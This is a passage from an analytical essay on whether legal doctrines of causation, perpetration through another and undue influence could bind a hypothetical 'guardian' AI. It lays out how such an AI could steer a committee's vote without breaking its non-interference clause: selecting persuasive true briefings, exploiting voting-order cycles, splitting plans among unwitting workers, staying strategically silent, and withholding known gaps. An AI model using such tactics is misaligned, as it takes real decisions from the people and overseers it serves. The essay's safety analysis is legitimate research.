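People also find fewer gaps because they consider fewer plans. Suppose a clause covers 99.9% of the ways to steer a vote. If the gaps are scattered at random, a person who thinks of ten ways has about a 1% chance of finding one that the clause misses, while a machine that generates 10,000 has a better than 99.99% chance. Real gaps probably cluster, so closing one closes others, which lowers the machine's chance. But if the machine finds a gap and the plan that uses it scores best, there is no reason for it to reject that plan.

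Some people do search for gaps on purpose, and tax advisers earn a living from it. Arbital acknowledges that when a government outlaws a profitable scheme, people often move to a similar one that barely complies. *Hacking the Tax Code*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, predicts that machine-learning systems will routinely find such schemes because "their only constraints are the rules of the system".

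Courts can respond to people who exploit gaps in the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which proposes designing AI systems around legal rules and concepts, notes that judges have established methods for interpreting unclear rules and build up precedents for later cases. But courts can act only if somebody notices the scheme and brings a case. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, quotes Schneier's thought experiment about an AI with all the world's laws and financial data and the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier guesses that some of its tricks would be beyond human comprehension, so nobody would realise they were happening.

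The guardian would be the best source of information about gaps in its clause, but it might have reason not to disclose them. According to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, people who know that a contract lacks a term sometimes stay silent when raising it would cost them money. The paper adds that a powerful AI that expects its designers to rewrite its goals may withhold information to keep its current ones.

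Vague words in legal tests, such as "free" and "vulnerable", offer some protection against an optimiser, but that protection may not last. *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* (2022), a report of a talk by Schneier, says that ambiguity helps to defend a system of rules because AI systems cope badly with it, but that this weakness is unlikely to last. Kolt describes AI systems that already interpret contracts and help judges draft opinions. A guardian that can predict how a judge would read "vulnerable" will not be much constrained by the word.

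### What the doctrines leave open in the committee's case

Tailored briefings, one of the guardian's options, avoid the exceptions for deception and mistake because they are accurate. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper about a tool for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, notes that persuasion can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates. Even a member who evaluates every reason in her briefing cannot easily evaluate the guardian's choice of that briefing over 9,999 others.

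The guardian could also appeal to motives the members already have. Suppose one member has wanted the programme's building for her department for years. When she asks what closure would involve, the guardian accurately mentions that the building would become vacant. Her vote for closure is voluntary, because nobody has pressured her and she wanted the building before the guardian existed. She also means to exploit the situation, as Hart and Honoré's formula requires.

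Timing and order can decide a vote even when nobody changes his mind. Suppose the committee must choose among closing the programme, keeping it under stricter safety rules, and leaving it alone, and its members rank these options as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Close | Stricter rules | Leave alone |
| Three | Stricter rules | Leave alone | Close |
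| Three | Leave alone | Close | Stricter rules |

(The members in the bottom row think a programme bound by strict rules is a waste of money.) In head-to-head votes, closure beats stricter rules, stricter rules beat leaving the programme alone, and leaving it alone beats closure, each by six to three. If the committee first chooses between stricter rules and leaving the programme alone, and then puts the winner against closure, the programme closes. If closure is in the first vote, the programme survives. So if the chair asks the guardian which order would be most convenient, the guardian's answer can decide whether the programme survives.

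Such cycles may be rare, but a guardian that knew the members well would recognise one. Every vote would be free, deliberate and informed, so under the doctrine of the intervening act the result would be the committee's own. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on how people work with language models, similarly argues that keeping the final choice over an AI assistant's output does not give someone control over what the assistant does, and that the options shown can steer the choice.

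An optimiser could also divide a plan among several people. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for errands. One agent advertised for somebody to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Krook fears that an agent could split a crime into errands that are each legal and look harmless, such as renting storage space or buying tickets to a match, so that no worker sees the whole plan. The workers would then be innocent agents, although one who suspected the truth and deliberately avoided asking might still be guilty.

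Krook works through five scenarios, mainly under English law, and asks who would be criminally liable in each.

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent turns a lawful request into a crime | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The user orders a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, for negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
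| Several users give instructions | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Many agents instruct one another | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Krook counts one of these twenty answers as a clear yes, ten as dependent on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine as no, which must include the "very unlikely". Five of the nine are for AI agents, which a court cannot convict. The gap is widest in the top row, where a crime can occur without anyone being guilty of it.

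A non-interference clause would close part of this gap, because it binds the guardian whether or not a court could convict it. If the clause borrowed the doctrine of innocent agency, it would also cover a guardian that used unsuspecting people to do something forbidden. But the doctrine requires a forbidden act. Suppose three people who dislike the programme ask the guardian what they could usefully do this week. After hearing its answers, one requests the programme's accident records, one updates its cost estimate, and one invites a well-known critic to lunch with the committee's chair. None of this is forbidden, and all three know what they are doing. A court that reasoned as in *Field* might call them uninformed because they don't know about each other, but the committee, which makes the final decision, would still have all the information it needed.

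Sometimes the guardian can get the decision it wants by staying silent. Suppose a committee member has read, wrongly, that a similar programme abroad killed someone. Nobody asks the guardian about it, and the guardian does not bring it up. Her vote is uninformed, so it would not break a chain of causation, but the guardian has done nothing to start one. Economists distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is the ability to get the decision one wants in practice. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* applies this distinction to AI. The committee has all the formal authority, but a guardian that knows far more than the members, and chooses when to tell them, may have much of the real authority.

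A patient guardian could start years before the vote by answering thousands of questions about risk from members, students and journalists, with each answer leaving its reader slightly more cautious. Ten years later, the committee might want to close the programme before anyone has briefed it. Tests of foreseeability and intent connect particular conduct to a particular result, but no single answer would have made this result noticeably more likely. The guardian also wouldn't have replaced anyone's values suddenly, as Mele's manipulators do.

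A clause that forbids only what people object to may even encourage an AI to change what people object to. Goertzel's majority inhibition might do the same. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* describes the same problem with off-switches. If programmers make an AI want its off-switch pressed whenever humans want to press it, the AI has a reason to make humans not want to press it.

Finally, the guardian could influence many people very slightly. Suppose a million people vote on whether to elect a government that would close the programme, and each is equally likely to vote either way. If the guardian's answers lead one voter in a thousand to switch to the side that favours closure, that side's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 98%. Real voters tend to swing together, which makes a small influence much less effective. If these shared swings have a standard deviation of two percentage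 points, the same influence raises the chance only to about 52%, and the guardian would have to switch four voters in a hundred to reach 98%. Even then, the guardian would control nobody, and a court would struggle to attribute any single voter's choice to it.

The clause stays fixed in all these routes, but the guardian can also talk to the people who have to interpret it. Kolt warns that AI agents which help to write or enforce the law may shape the rules that bind them. He notes that Anthropic credits several of its Claude models with helping to write the document that guides Claude's behaviour, including by writing the first draft of some parts.

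### What the argument needs from the guardian

The argument assumes that the guardian would still like the programme closed and treats the clause as an obstacle. Kolt contrasts two views of law that show why this assumption matters. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a bad man would, caring only about the material consequences of breaking it. H.L.A. Hart, who co-wrote *Causation in the Law*, thought that in a healthy legal system people take an "internal point of view" and use the rules as standards for judging their own conduct. Someone who shares a rule's purpose has much less reason than Holmes's bad man to find out exactly where the rule ends.

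A guardian that took Hart's view of non-interference would care whether the committee was deciding for itself. If it noticed that the order of votes would settle the outcome, it could tell the chair, even if no rule covered the order of votes.

AI safety researchers have long wanted safeguards to work this way. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes between an AI that wants to do the right thing in some area, one that does not think or act there, and one that people merely try to stop. A guardian that still favours closure but has a non-interference clause added is the last of these. Arbital argues that designers should not run a search for ways round their own safeguards, even if they expect it to find nothing. Yudkowsky's *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* adds that the AI should ideally want the safeguard to be there.

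Nobody knows how to guarantee this. Arbital calls it a major open problem, and Kolt leaves open whether researchers can build agents that take the internal point of view. He points out that getting AI agents to follow instructions reliably is already hard, and that they tend to game whatever measure people use to check them. A more modest aim is an AI that obeys existing law. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, calls for government AI agents that refuse to break a core set of laws, rather than "AI henchmen" loyal only to their bosses. Such an agent would refuse to forge the accident report, but it could still send the tailored briefings, which break no law.

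Even a guardian that sincerely wanted people to decide for themselves would need a test for when they were doing so. If it took that test from existing legal doctrines, it could choose the most persuasive of 10,000 accurate briefings for each member and still believe in good faith that it had left the decision to them.

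## The case that law already handles very unequal parties

A defender of the legal model could reply that the committee example uses the wrong law. Where one side knew far more than the other or had a much stronger will, courts have found ways to hold the stronger side responsible or to undo what it had done. Such cases have involved husbands who ran the family's money, a man who claimed to come from Sirius, and a woman who convinced a policeman that an evil Cat King was threatening the world. The judges and scholars who developed these rules were not writing about a guardian AI, but their rules support the defence better than the English formula about free, deliberate and informed acts does.

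### Acts that belong to two people

In *Novus Actus and Beyond*, Antje du Bois-Pedain argues that English courts cannot explain their own decisions with that formula. In one case, a gunman used another person as a shield, and a police officer fired back and killed that person. The officer's shot was voluntary enough to create civil liability for negligence, yet it did not break the chain of causation between the gunman and the death. In other cases, a wounded person dies after a doctor treats the wound badly. The attacker remains responsible for the death, and the doctor may be responsible too.

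Du Bois-Pedain prefers the account of Joel Feinberg, who saw nothing mysterious in causing another person's voluntary act. Feinberg compared influence to pulling a trigger. If a slight, everyday stimulus is enough to make someone act, their own character explains most of what they do. If it takes a very strong stimulus to make them do something they would almost certainly have resisted, the act belongs to the influencer as well as to them.

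She applies this to *Wallace*, the acid attack whose victim later asked Belgian doctors to end his life. The defence argued that his carefully considered request, or the doctors' decision to grant it, broke the chain of causation. The trial judge agreed and ruled that there was no murder case to answer, until the Court of Appeal sent the question to the jury. The victim had put up with painful treatment in the hope of regaining some independence, and he asked to die only when his doctors ruled out any improvement. It took the ruin of his whole life to bring him to that decision, and ruining his life was what the attacker had wanted. Du Bois-Pedain concludes that the decision was at least as much the attacker's as his own, even though he was of sound mind and knew exactly what he was asking for. (The jury did not find that the attacker had caused his death.)

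If one act can belong to two parties, the committee's vote could be both the members' own free decision and the guardian's doing. A court could then hold the guardian responsible for the result it arranged without finding that the members were confused, frightened or ill, and without treating nine competent adults as puppets.

### How expectable the act was

Under Feinberg's test, the more expectable an act is, voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the causal link. He did not define "expectable", but du Bois-Pedain infers from his examples that it covers both common reactions and those that would surprise almost everybody but that the influencer expects because he knows something special about the person. Feinberg imagines a Mr Firmview, who has firmly decided to shoot anyone who says a certain thing to him, and a Mr Blue, who knows this and says it on purpose. Few people could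 have predicted the shooting, but Mr Blue did, so it is his doing too, even though Mr Firmview chose freely.

This test suits a guardian AI much better than the formula does because it depends on what the influencer can predict. It even distinguishes the guardian from the clerk who happened to send the same nine briefings, since the clerk could not predict how anyone would vote.

Du Bois-Pedain argues that an influencer who consciously exploits another person's inclinations or weaknesses is not excused by how little prompting that person needed. The guardian wrote each briefing around one member's inclinations, so on her view it shares responsibility for the closure. This holds even though a tailored briefing is a gentle push, perhaps two pages long with one well-chosen comparison, and the vote looks like the member's own.

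Unfortunately, the test also covers nearly everything else a strong predictor does, including every side effect of the warning about the freezer. A human adviser who gave the same warning could truthfully say he had no idea what would happen to the town's hotels, but the guardian could almost never claim that kind of ignorance.

A drafter might try to solve this with a threshold, so that the clause attributes to the guardian every result to which it gave a chance of 90% or more. In the earlier calculation, a guardian that considered 10,000 messages for each member had a 99.7% chance of a majority for closure, so the closure would be attributed to it. A guardian that considered only ten messages for each member had an 88% chance, so it could usually win the vote without crossing the threshold. The threshold would also have to apply to the meeting's result, not to each member's vote, because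 even with 10,000 messages a member's chance of voting for closure was only about 87%.

Du Bois-Pedain offers two better ways to narrow the rule. One is to hold people responsible for exploiting a weakness only when they directly intend the result. She gives the example of a woman who leaves her boyfriend although he has credibly threatened to kill himself if she does. The woman foresees his death but does not want it, and du Bois-Pedain suggests that we may not want the law to treat it as her doing. This limit would also excuse the guardian for the hotels, but it would bring back the problem of establishing the guardian's purpose.

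Her other limit comes from *Hughes*, a case about a man who drove without a licence or insurance. He was driving carefully when an overtired driver on heroin swerved into his path and died in the collision. A statute made it an offence to cause death by driving while unlicensed or uninsured, but the Supreme Court held that Hughes had not caused the death, because nothing about his driving was open to criticism. Du Bois-Pedain reads this as a general principle that people answer for a result only if their conduct created the kind of risk the rule exists to prevent.

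This principle could help a great deal with over-attribution. If the non-interference clause is meant to stop the guardian from making other people's decisions for them, empty hotels after an honest warning are not the kind of harm it is meant to prevent, even if the guardian clearly foresaw them. The lost parliamentary seat is a harder case, because an election is the kind of decision the clause protects. To use the principle, the drafter would still have to supply the missing definition of interference by stating which effects on other people's decisions are objectionable.

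Du Bois-Pedain also doesn't think that anyone can turn her approach into a set of instructions. Williams ended his article with a draft clause for a criminal code, but she declines to write one because expectability, intention and the other factors are matters of degree. She calls the attempt to fix them in strict rules "a fool's errand". Leaving these factors to judgment is reasonable for a judge, who hears both sides and has months to think about one death. But a guardian AI that weighed them itself would be judging its own case, and it might persuade any human it asked to weigh them instead.

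### What became of Field's conviction

Du Bois-Pedain also used Feinberg's test to defend the verdict in *Field*. She rejected the 2021 appeal judges' reasoning about the whisky, but thought that Field's long campaign to undermine the man's sanity had made the man's drinking much more expectable.

The Court of Appeal (2026) has since quashed the conviction. The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, had referred the case to the court in August 2025. Field's lawyers relied partly on the law of sexual offences. They argued that, under that law, deception invalidates consent only if it concerns the nature of the act or the identity of the other person. Field's alleged deception concerned neither, since he had hidden only what he hoped the whisky would do.

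The judges held that Field's secret intention did not change the act of drinking or stop the man's decision from being free, deliberate and informed. There was also no evidence that Field had administered the alcohol. They said his conduct with the whisky was not materially different in law from that of the drug supplier in Kennedy's case. They also found that the trial judge had in effect taken the question of voluntariness from the jury, and had given confusing directions about a sedative and a suggestion of smothering. They ordered a retrial. Because the Court of Appeal had now decided the same point in opposite ways, they gave the prosecution leave to appeal to the Supreme Court.

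Unless the Supreme Court disagrees, a committee member who doesn't know that the guardian favours closure is still casting an informed vote, so the guardian would not need to disclose its preference in its briefings. The Court of Appeal reached this result by applying the formula more faithfully than the judges did in 2021. Feinberg's rule, the English rule best able to cope with very unequal parties, therefore remains a scholar's proposal, and the rule that courts apply has become narrower.

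### Control through superior knowledge

German criminal law deals better with very unequal parties, because its doctrine of perpetration through another considers how much control the influencer had as well as the state of the intermediary. *Grundfälle zur mittelbaren Täterschaft, § 25 I Alt. 2 StGB* (Koch, 2008), a guide to the basic cases, describes three ways to have such control: exploiting the intermediary's mistake, forcing him to act, or commanding an organisation that reliably carries out orders.

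The Sirius case, which the Federal Court of Justice (the Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH) decided in 1983, is an example of control through a mistake. A man told a gullible woman that he came from Sirius and that she could reach a higher form of existence by leaving her body. He said that a new body was waiting for her, but that she would need money in her new life, so he advised her to take out life insurance and name him as the beneficiary. She believed him and made an attempt on her life, which failed. The court held him guilty of attempted murder because she had not understood that she would die, and he had therefore used her as "a tool against herself".

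In the Sirius case the deceived woman had committed no crime, whereas in the Cat King case of 1988 the deceived man was told to kill someone else. Hefendehl gives the trial court's findings in the lecture notes *Täterschaftliche Tatbegehung (Teil 3)*. A woman used acting tricks and pretended powers of hypnosis and clairvoyance to persuade a suggestible policeman that the Cat King had embodied evil for thousands of years and now threatened the world. She had him perform tests of courage, receive a Catholic baptism and swear eternal loyalty to her. When her former boyfriend married, she told the policeman that the Cat King demanded the new wife as a sacrifice and would otherwise destroy millions of people.

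The policeman realised that this would be murder and objected that the Bible forbids killing. She replied that the prohibition did not apply to them because they had a divine mission. He thought about the millions, went to the wife's flower shop and attacked her with a knife, but she survived.

The BGH convicted him of attempted manslaughter. His mistaken belief that the law let him trade one life for many did not excuse him, because he was a police officer and could have asked someone he trusted. The court also held the woman responsible as a perpetrator acting through him. It saw no reason why knowledge he could have had, but lacked, should reduce her control over him.

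So German law already accepts that a person can be fully responsible for an attack he commits while the person behind him also counts as its perpetrator. Lawyers call this second person "the perpetrator behind the perpetrator". Küpper, in *Der Täter hinter dem Täter*, recalls that the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel thought this was no concept at all. Küpper himself accepts it only in narrow exceptions. He argues that perpetration through another originally served to prevent crimes without a perpetrator, and that there is little need for it when the law can punish both people anyway.

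A non-interference clause could use the idea without raising concerns about punishment. It would still need a basis for saying that the guardian had control. In the Sirius and Cat King cases, control came from knowing a fact that the other person did not. The man in the Sirius case knew that the woman would die, and the woman in the Cat King case knew that there was no Cat King. In the committee's case, the guardian has told the members every material fact about the programme, but it knows better than they do how they will react.

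German law gives that kind of knowledge little weight. Hefendehl reports wide agreement that a mere error of motive does not normally give the influencer control. If someone falsely tells a husband that a neighbour is sleeping with his wife, and the husband beats the neighbour up, the liar has only incited the beating. The husband understood everything legally relevant about his act and was wrong only about his reason for it. It is hard to see how a true statement about someone's reasons could give control when a lie about them does not.

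One of Koch's cases closely resembles the committee's. A witness lies in court to get his enemy imprisoned, and the judges believe him and convict. According to the prevailing view, the witness has unlawfully imprisoned his enemy through the judges, because he knew the facts and they did not. Koch disagrees because a criminal court has a duty to investigate the truth and weighs the evidence freely, so the witness influences the judges' decision but does not control it. Koch would judge differently if the witness had deceived a police officer into making a provisional arrest, since an officer has no duty to investigate so thoroughly.

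The committee is more like the judges than the police officer, because its job is to make up its own mind. On Koch's view, even a forged accident report might not make it the guardian's tool. On the prevailing view, a forged report would do so, but an accurate briefing would not, because the members would then know the facts as well as the guardian does.

German law has another test that does compare what the two parties know. When someone knowingly takes a risk and is harmed, another person involved can be responsible if he understood the risk better because he knew more. Koch mentions this rule when discussing a case about a heroin syringe. The guardian would understand almost every risk better than any human, so the rule would make it responsible for almost every risk that people took with its help, unless it first shared what it knew. That would give the guardian a good reason to be candid,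 but no reason to choose its candid words at random.

### Weaknesses that the influencer did not cause

German law is perhaps most useful here for how it treats people who are already vulnerable. BGH (2023) concerned a man who had spent weeks humiliating, threatening and isolating his companion, a severely depressed 77-year-old man who depended on him emotionally. One night he spent more than eight hours pressuring the companion by telephone and repeatedly told him to kill himself. The companion attempted suicide and survived. The court upheld a conviction for attempted manslaughter through another.

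It set out two requirements. The victim's decision must not have been freely responsible, at least as the influencer saw it, and the influencer must have steered events with the will to control them. A decision is freely responsible only if the victim can understand and weigh the choice, knows everything relevant to it, and decides with a certain permanence and inner firmness. Coercion, threats, deception and other improper influence can prevent this. Whether the influencer had control depends on all the circumstances, including how severely the victim was impaired and how strongly the influencer steered him.

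It is enough that the influencer recognises the impairment and uses it to bring about the suicide through superior knowledge or will, even if he did not cause the impairment. The victim's emotional dependence, or a close relationship of trust that makes the victim unusually open to suggestion, does not excuse him either. Under this rule, if a committee member had a depressive illness and the guardian used her hopelessness to win her vote, it could not plead that she was ill before they met.

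The BGH (2025) applied similar principles to a retired doctor who had helped a woman of 37 to end her life during an acute depression. In her last weeks she changed her mind repeatedly, sometimes within minutes, and apologised to him for the "eternal back and forth". She feared surviving another attempt with injuries, and he falsely promised to make sure she died this time. The court held that her decision was not free because her illness distorted her judgement, her wish to die was not firm, and his lie had removed the fear holding her back. His lawyers objected that she had performed the last act herself. The court replied that when a decision is not free, any deliberate steering of events can be enough to make the influencer a perpetrator.

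In that decision the BGH called free responsibility a normative test, to be applied by judges rather than medical experts. It added that outside influence can count against freedom if it works through coercion, threats, deception "or in another way" and is liable to impair a reflective decision in keeping with the person's own view of herself. The phrase "or in another way" is the most promising wording in either decision for protecting people from a superhuman persuader. A bold judge might say that choosing the most effective of 10,000 true briefings is another way of impairing reflection.

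But under the same decision, a court can deny free responsibility only if there was a deficit in how the person formed her will. The woman in that case was ill, undecided and deceived. A committee member who reads a tailored briefing may reflect more carefully than she otherwise would, and the guardian can word the briefing to suit her view of herself, because that persuades her. The better a persuader is, the less often it needs to frighten people, lie to them or do anything else that a German court would recognise as an impairment.

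Both rulings also concern suicide, which is irreversible. The 2025 judges stressed that life is a supreme value in explaining why the decisions of mentally ill people need especially careful examination. A court would probably not require the same inner firmness before accepting a vote on a research budget.

### Orders that somebody will carry out

Someone can commit a crime through an organisation even when the person who carries it out is fully responsible for it. In February 1989 a 22-year-old tried to climb the Berlin Wall, and a border guard shot him dead. The guard was acting under orders that originated with East Germany's National Defence Council. In 1994 Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held members of the council responsible as perpetrators acting through the border guards. The court did not decide whether the guard was fully responsible himself, because that would not have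 changed the result.

Hefendehl explains this by comparing a commander in such an apparatus with someone who incites a crime. The inciter has to find a person, convince him and hope that he goes through with it. The commander only has to give the order, because he can replace anyone who refuses, so he controls the result without needing to control any particular soldier.

The guardian is in nearly the same position. It needs five votes from any of the members, so one member's refusal hardly matters. The doctrine shows that lawyers can attribute a collective result to someone without first proving that he dominated each participant, which the English formula does not allow.

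The doctrine would not cover the committee, though. The guardian gives no orders, and it cannot dismiss a member who ignores it. Most scholars who accept this form of control outside the state confine it to organisations that have broken away from the law, such as those resembling the mafia. The BGH has also applied it to businesses, but Küpper would restrict it to the abuse of state power. He reports the common objection that a company's employees are not interchangeable and that companies have not entirely left the law behind. Both points also apply to a lawful committee. A drafter could drop these limits and require only a nearly guaranteed result, but the clause would then have the same problem as Feinberg's test, because the guardian's honest warnings also have nearly guaranteed results.

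### Undue influence

Civil courts have an older way of dealing with unequal parties, which can apply even if the weaker one understood what they were doing. Under the English doctrine of undue influence, a court can cancel a gift or contract that one person obtained by abusing another's trust. The leading modern case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)*, in which the House of Lords decided a group of appeals in 2001 involving wives who had mortgaged their share of the family home to secure their husbands' business debts.

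The Lords explained how a claimant can prove undue influence without direct evidence of what happened in private. She can do this by showing that she placed trust and confidence in the other person, and that the transaction calls for an explanation because ordinary motives do not readily account for it. The other side will then probably lose unless it produces evidence that she acted freely. In some relationships, including solicitor and client, doctor and patient, and guardian and ward, the law presumes the influence, and she need only show that the transaction calls for an explanation. The Lords also accepted that a person may fully understand a transaction and still be under undue influence.

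This is a strong point for the defenders because it means English law already has a doctrine under which an informed adult's agreement does not settle the matter. The doctrine puts the burden on the party that knows more. A clause modelled on it could presume that everyone who consults the guardian is under its influence and require the guardian to justify any suspicious result.

The committee's vote would probably not look suspicious. A large gift to a spiritual adviser calls for an explanation, but committees often close research programmes, and caution about accidents is an ordinary motive. In *Etridge* the Lords thought that even a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts does not usually call for an explanation, since she often has good reasons of her own to support the business. If the vote did look suspicious, the guardian would have to persuade a court that it had not unduly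 influenced the committee, which a superhumanly persuasive AI would be very good at doing.

The remedy is also a problem. A court can cancel a mortgage and give the wife her house back. A committee can vote again, but its members can't forget the briefings they have read, and by then the programme's scientists may have found other jobs. If the guardian has shifted the opinions of a million voters very slightly over ten years, a court has no single transaction to cancel.

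In practice the doctrine relies heavily on independent advice. *Etridge* requires a bank in this position to take reasonable steps to satisfy itself that the wife understands what she is agreeing to, usually by having a solicitor explain it to her. That works because the husband has no influence over the solicitor. The committee could appoint its own adviser, but he might not be independent of the guardian, because he would read journals and newspapers whose writers had been consulting it for years, and might well consult it himself.

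An adviser might not help enough even if the guardian could not reach him. Suppose his advice halved the effect of every briefing. In the earlier calculation with 10,000 messages, a member's chance of voting for closure would fall from 87% to about 72%, and the chance of a majority from 99.7% to about 93%.

### Why accessory liability does not close the gap

Even if the guardian helped or encouraged the members rather than performing the act through them, it would not be an accessory, because accessory liability requires a wrong and a lawful vote is not one. Du Bois-Pedain thinks, unlike Williams, that an accessory's influence can be a cause of the crime, but she accepts that the accessory's liability depends on the principal's carrying out the conduct that the offence forbids. Küpper notes that German law likewise requires an intentional offence by the person incited for incitement.

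German law on suicide shows the consequences of this between humans. Suicide is not an offence there, so inciting a freely responsible suicide is not an offence either, whatever the inciter's motives, as the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) confirmed in 2023. Koch gives the example of a doctor who is having an affair with a patient's wife and falsely tells the patient that he has incurable cancer and will die in agony within weeks. The patient kills himself, as the doctor had foreseen.

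Koch thinks the doctor goes free. The patient knew he was ending his life and was mistaken only about his reasons, so the doctor did not control the act. Nor did the doctor incite an offence, because the patient committed none. Other scholars would convict the doctor because they think a decision based on such a lie is not voluntary. Their argument is probably stronger today, since the BGH now says that a free decision requires knowledge of all the relevant facts, although in 2023 it did not settle the scholars' dispute about errors of motive. But their argument depends on the lie. If the diagnosis had been true, and the doctor had delivered it in the words most likely to make the patient despair, they would have had to find something else that impaired the patient's decision.

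A drafter could drop the requirement of a wrong and make the guardian responsible for encouraging any decision outside its mandate. But very little is needed for something to count as encouragement, as the remark "oh goody" showed in *Giannetto*. If a committee member asks about accidents abroad and the guardian lists them, it has encouraged her to vote for closure. Only the requirement of intent would then distinguish answering her question from campaigning for closure, and that requirement has its own difficulties.

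Koch is unhappy with his own conclusion about the doctor and suggests a new offence of promoting a suicide for selfish reasons. England already has a broader offence. Suicide has been lawful there since 1961, but intentionally encouraging it is a crime. The prosecutor has to prove only what the defendant did and what he intended by it, not whose act the death was or that the victim was deceived or ill. A non-interference clause could similarly forbid the guardian to push for a particular result in a vote, whether or not the result would count as the guardian's doing.

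## The case for limiting the guardian's influence instead of attributing outcomes

A rule against pushing for a particular result works without anyone deciding whose act the vote was. A designer could go further and stop using attribution to restrain the guardian. Courts use attribution to settle who must answer for something that has already happened, and few people rely on it for protection. A shopkeeper can use the law of theft to establish who is to blame for missing cash, but she still empties the till every night. On this view, designers should limit the guardian's influence over people and leave investigators to decide afterwards whose act it was. The parts of this view come from several authors, most of whom were writing about much weaker systems.

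### Whether to patch the design or replace it

In a comment on Arbital's entry about nearest unblocked strategies, Paul Christiano accepted most of the argument, but he took the need to keep adding exceptions to an explicitly defined goal as a reason not to build a system that maximises such a goal. He expected reasonable people to explore designs that might work, or that fail for subtle reasons, instead of repeatedly repairing one that obviously fails. If he is right, a guardian that minimises the chance of catastrophe, with an added penalty for interference, is a bad design, and better legal wording for the penalty will not fix it.

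Yudkowsky replied that he had trouble finding where they disagreed, but suggested it might be over whether advanced AI systems will, in one way or another, pick the highest-scoring option from an enormous range. He thought they would. Christiano had hopes for "approval agents", which take whatever action their overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky bet that such an agent, once worked out in more detail, would also turn out to search for a maximum.

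The committee example supports Yudkowsky's bet. Suppose an overseer rates every briefing, and the guardian sends each member the one that the overseer would rate highest. The overseer is also a human reader, so the guardian is now searching for the words most likely to persuade the overseer. But Christiano's advice still seems sound. It would be better to remove the guardian's reason for steering the vote than to keep listing forbidden ways of steering it.

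### Giving no credit for changed minds

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to remove that reason. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to damage on purpose and people find it hard to specify what it should be like, as with a person's political beliefs. Hardly anyone would want to write down which political beliefs a machine should reward, so the proposal is meant to leave the machine with no incentive to change those beliefs in any direction.

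In the committee's case, the guardian's influence runs along a chain:

message → belief → vote → closure → lower chance of catastrophe

An ordinary optimiser predicts the effects of each possible message along the whole chain and sends the one with the best final result. Farquhar and colleagues cut the first link, between message and belief, but only in the calculation that scores the messages. The system scores each message as if the members held the beliefs they would have had if it had taken some default action, such as sending a randomly chosen accurate answer.

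Let *a* be a message, *d* the default message, and B(*a*) the beliefs people form after *a*. An ordinary optimiser chooses *a* to maximise U(*a*, B(*a*)). A system with a path-specific objective instead maximises U(*a*, B(*d*)). B(*d*) does not depend on which message the system sends, so the system cannot raise its score by changing people's beliefs.

Suppose closure is worth 10 points to the guardian. In the earlier calculation, choosing from 10,000 messages for each member gave it a 99.7% chance of a majority, so an ordinary optimiser scores its best briefings at 9.97 points and random ones at 5. With the path-specific objective, both score 5, and the guardian can choose between them only on other grounds, such as accuracy or length. It can no longer use closure to break a tie between two answers and then claim it was merely answering a question.

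Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulated world where an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to earn the 10 points. The path-specific agent scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long way.

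If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, even if the agent accidentally shoved them in, the agent takes the short way. A guardian might behave similarly. If an answer it chose for brevity happened to alarm the committee, it would be free to exploit the alarm, perhaps by having the closure papers ready.

Farquhar and colleagues' other experiment shows how much influence can remain when the system has no incentive to exert it. They used other researchers' simulation of systems that recommend articles, in which users grow more interested in the topics they see. From time to time, copies of the best-performing systems replace the worst, which rewards systems for making their users predictable. When Farquhar and colleagues removed that reward, users' tastes still drifted, though more slowly, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. Even random recommendations changed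 users' tastes somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because an accurate system shows people the same topics more often.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate thing is also "stable", meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and others influence them in many different directions. That may no longer hold if half the country consults the same AI. Farquhar and colleagues also concede that stability seems hard to prove, although a single example can prove instability.

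AI systems already influence people in ways nobody planned. Burtell and Woodside recall that Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language, and that he came to believe the model was sentient. A guardian could have unplanned effects on a much larger scale. Suppose its designers reward it for answers that people find helpful, and the most helpful answers also happen to make people slightly more afraid of research. The guardian would then spread that fear without choosing any answer because it caused fear.

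A worse problem is that the guardian's proper work also depends on changing people's beliefs. When it warns a laboratory about a faulty freezer, the warning prevents a catastrophe only if somebody believes it and repairs the freezer. If the guardian gets no credit for outcomes it causes by changing beliefs, warning the laboratory scores no better than saying nothing. Sending a robot to break in and repair the freezer would still earn full credit, because it doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, so the guardian would choose that over a warning.

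The designers could treat only some beliefs as delicate, so that the guardian gets credit for convincing people about freezers but not about research policy or elections. But the belief that the freezer was faulty is what makes the director resign and costs the governing party a seat. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to treat as delicate "a complicated ethical decision", and for a guardian it is much the same as deciding what counts as interference.

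The designers would also need a model of how messages change beliefs, which are hard to observe. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot measure the effects that the method relies on, so they would have to use simulations or make further assumptions. It might be simpler to remove warnings from the objective and have the guardian issue them by rule.

### A short list of permitted messages

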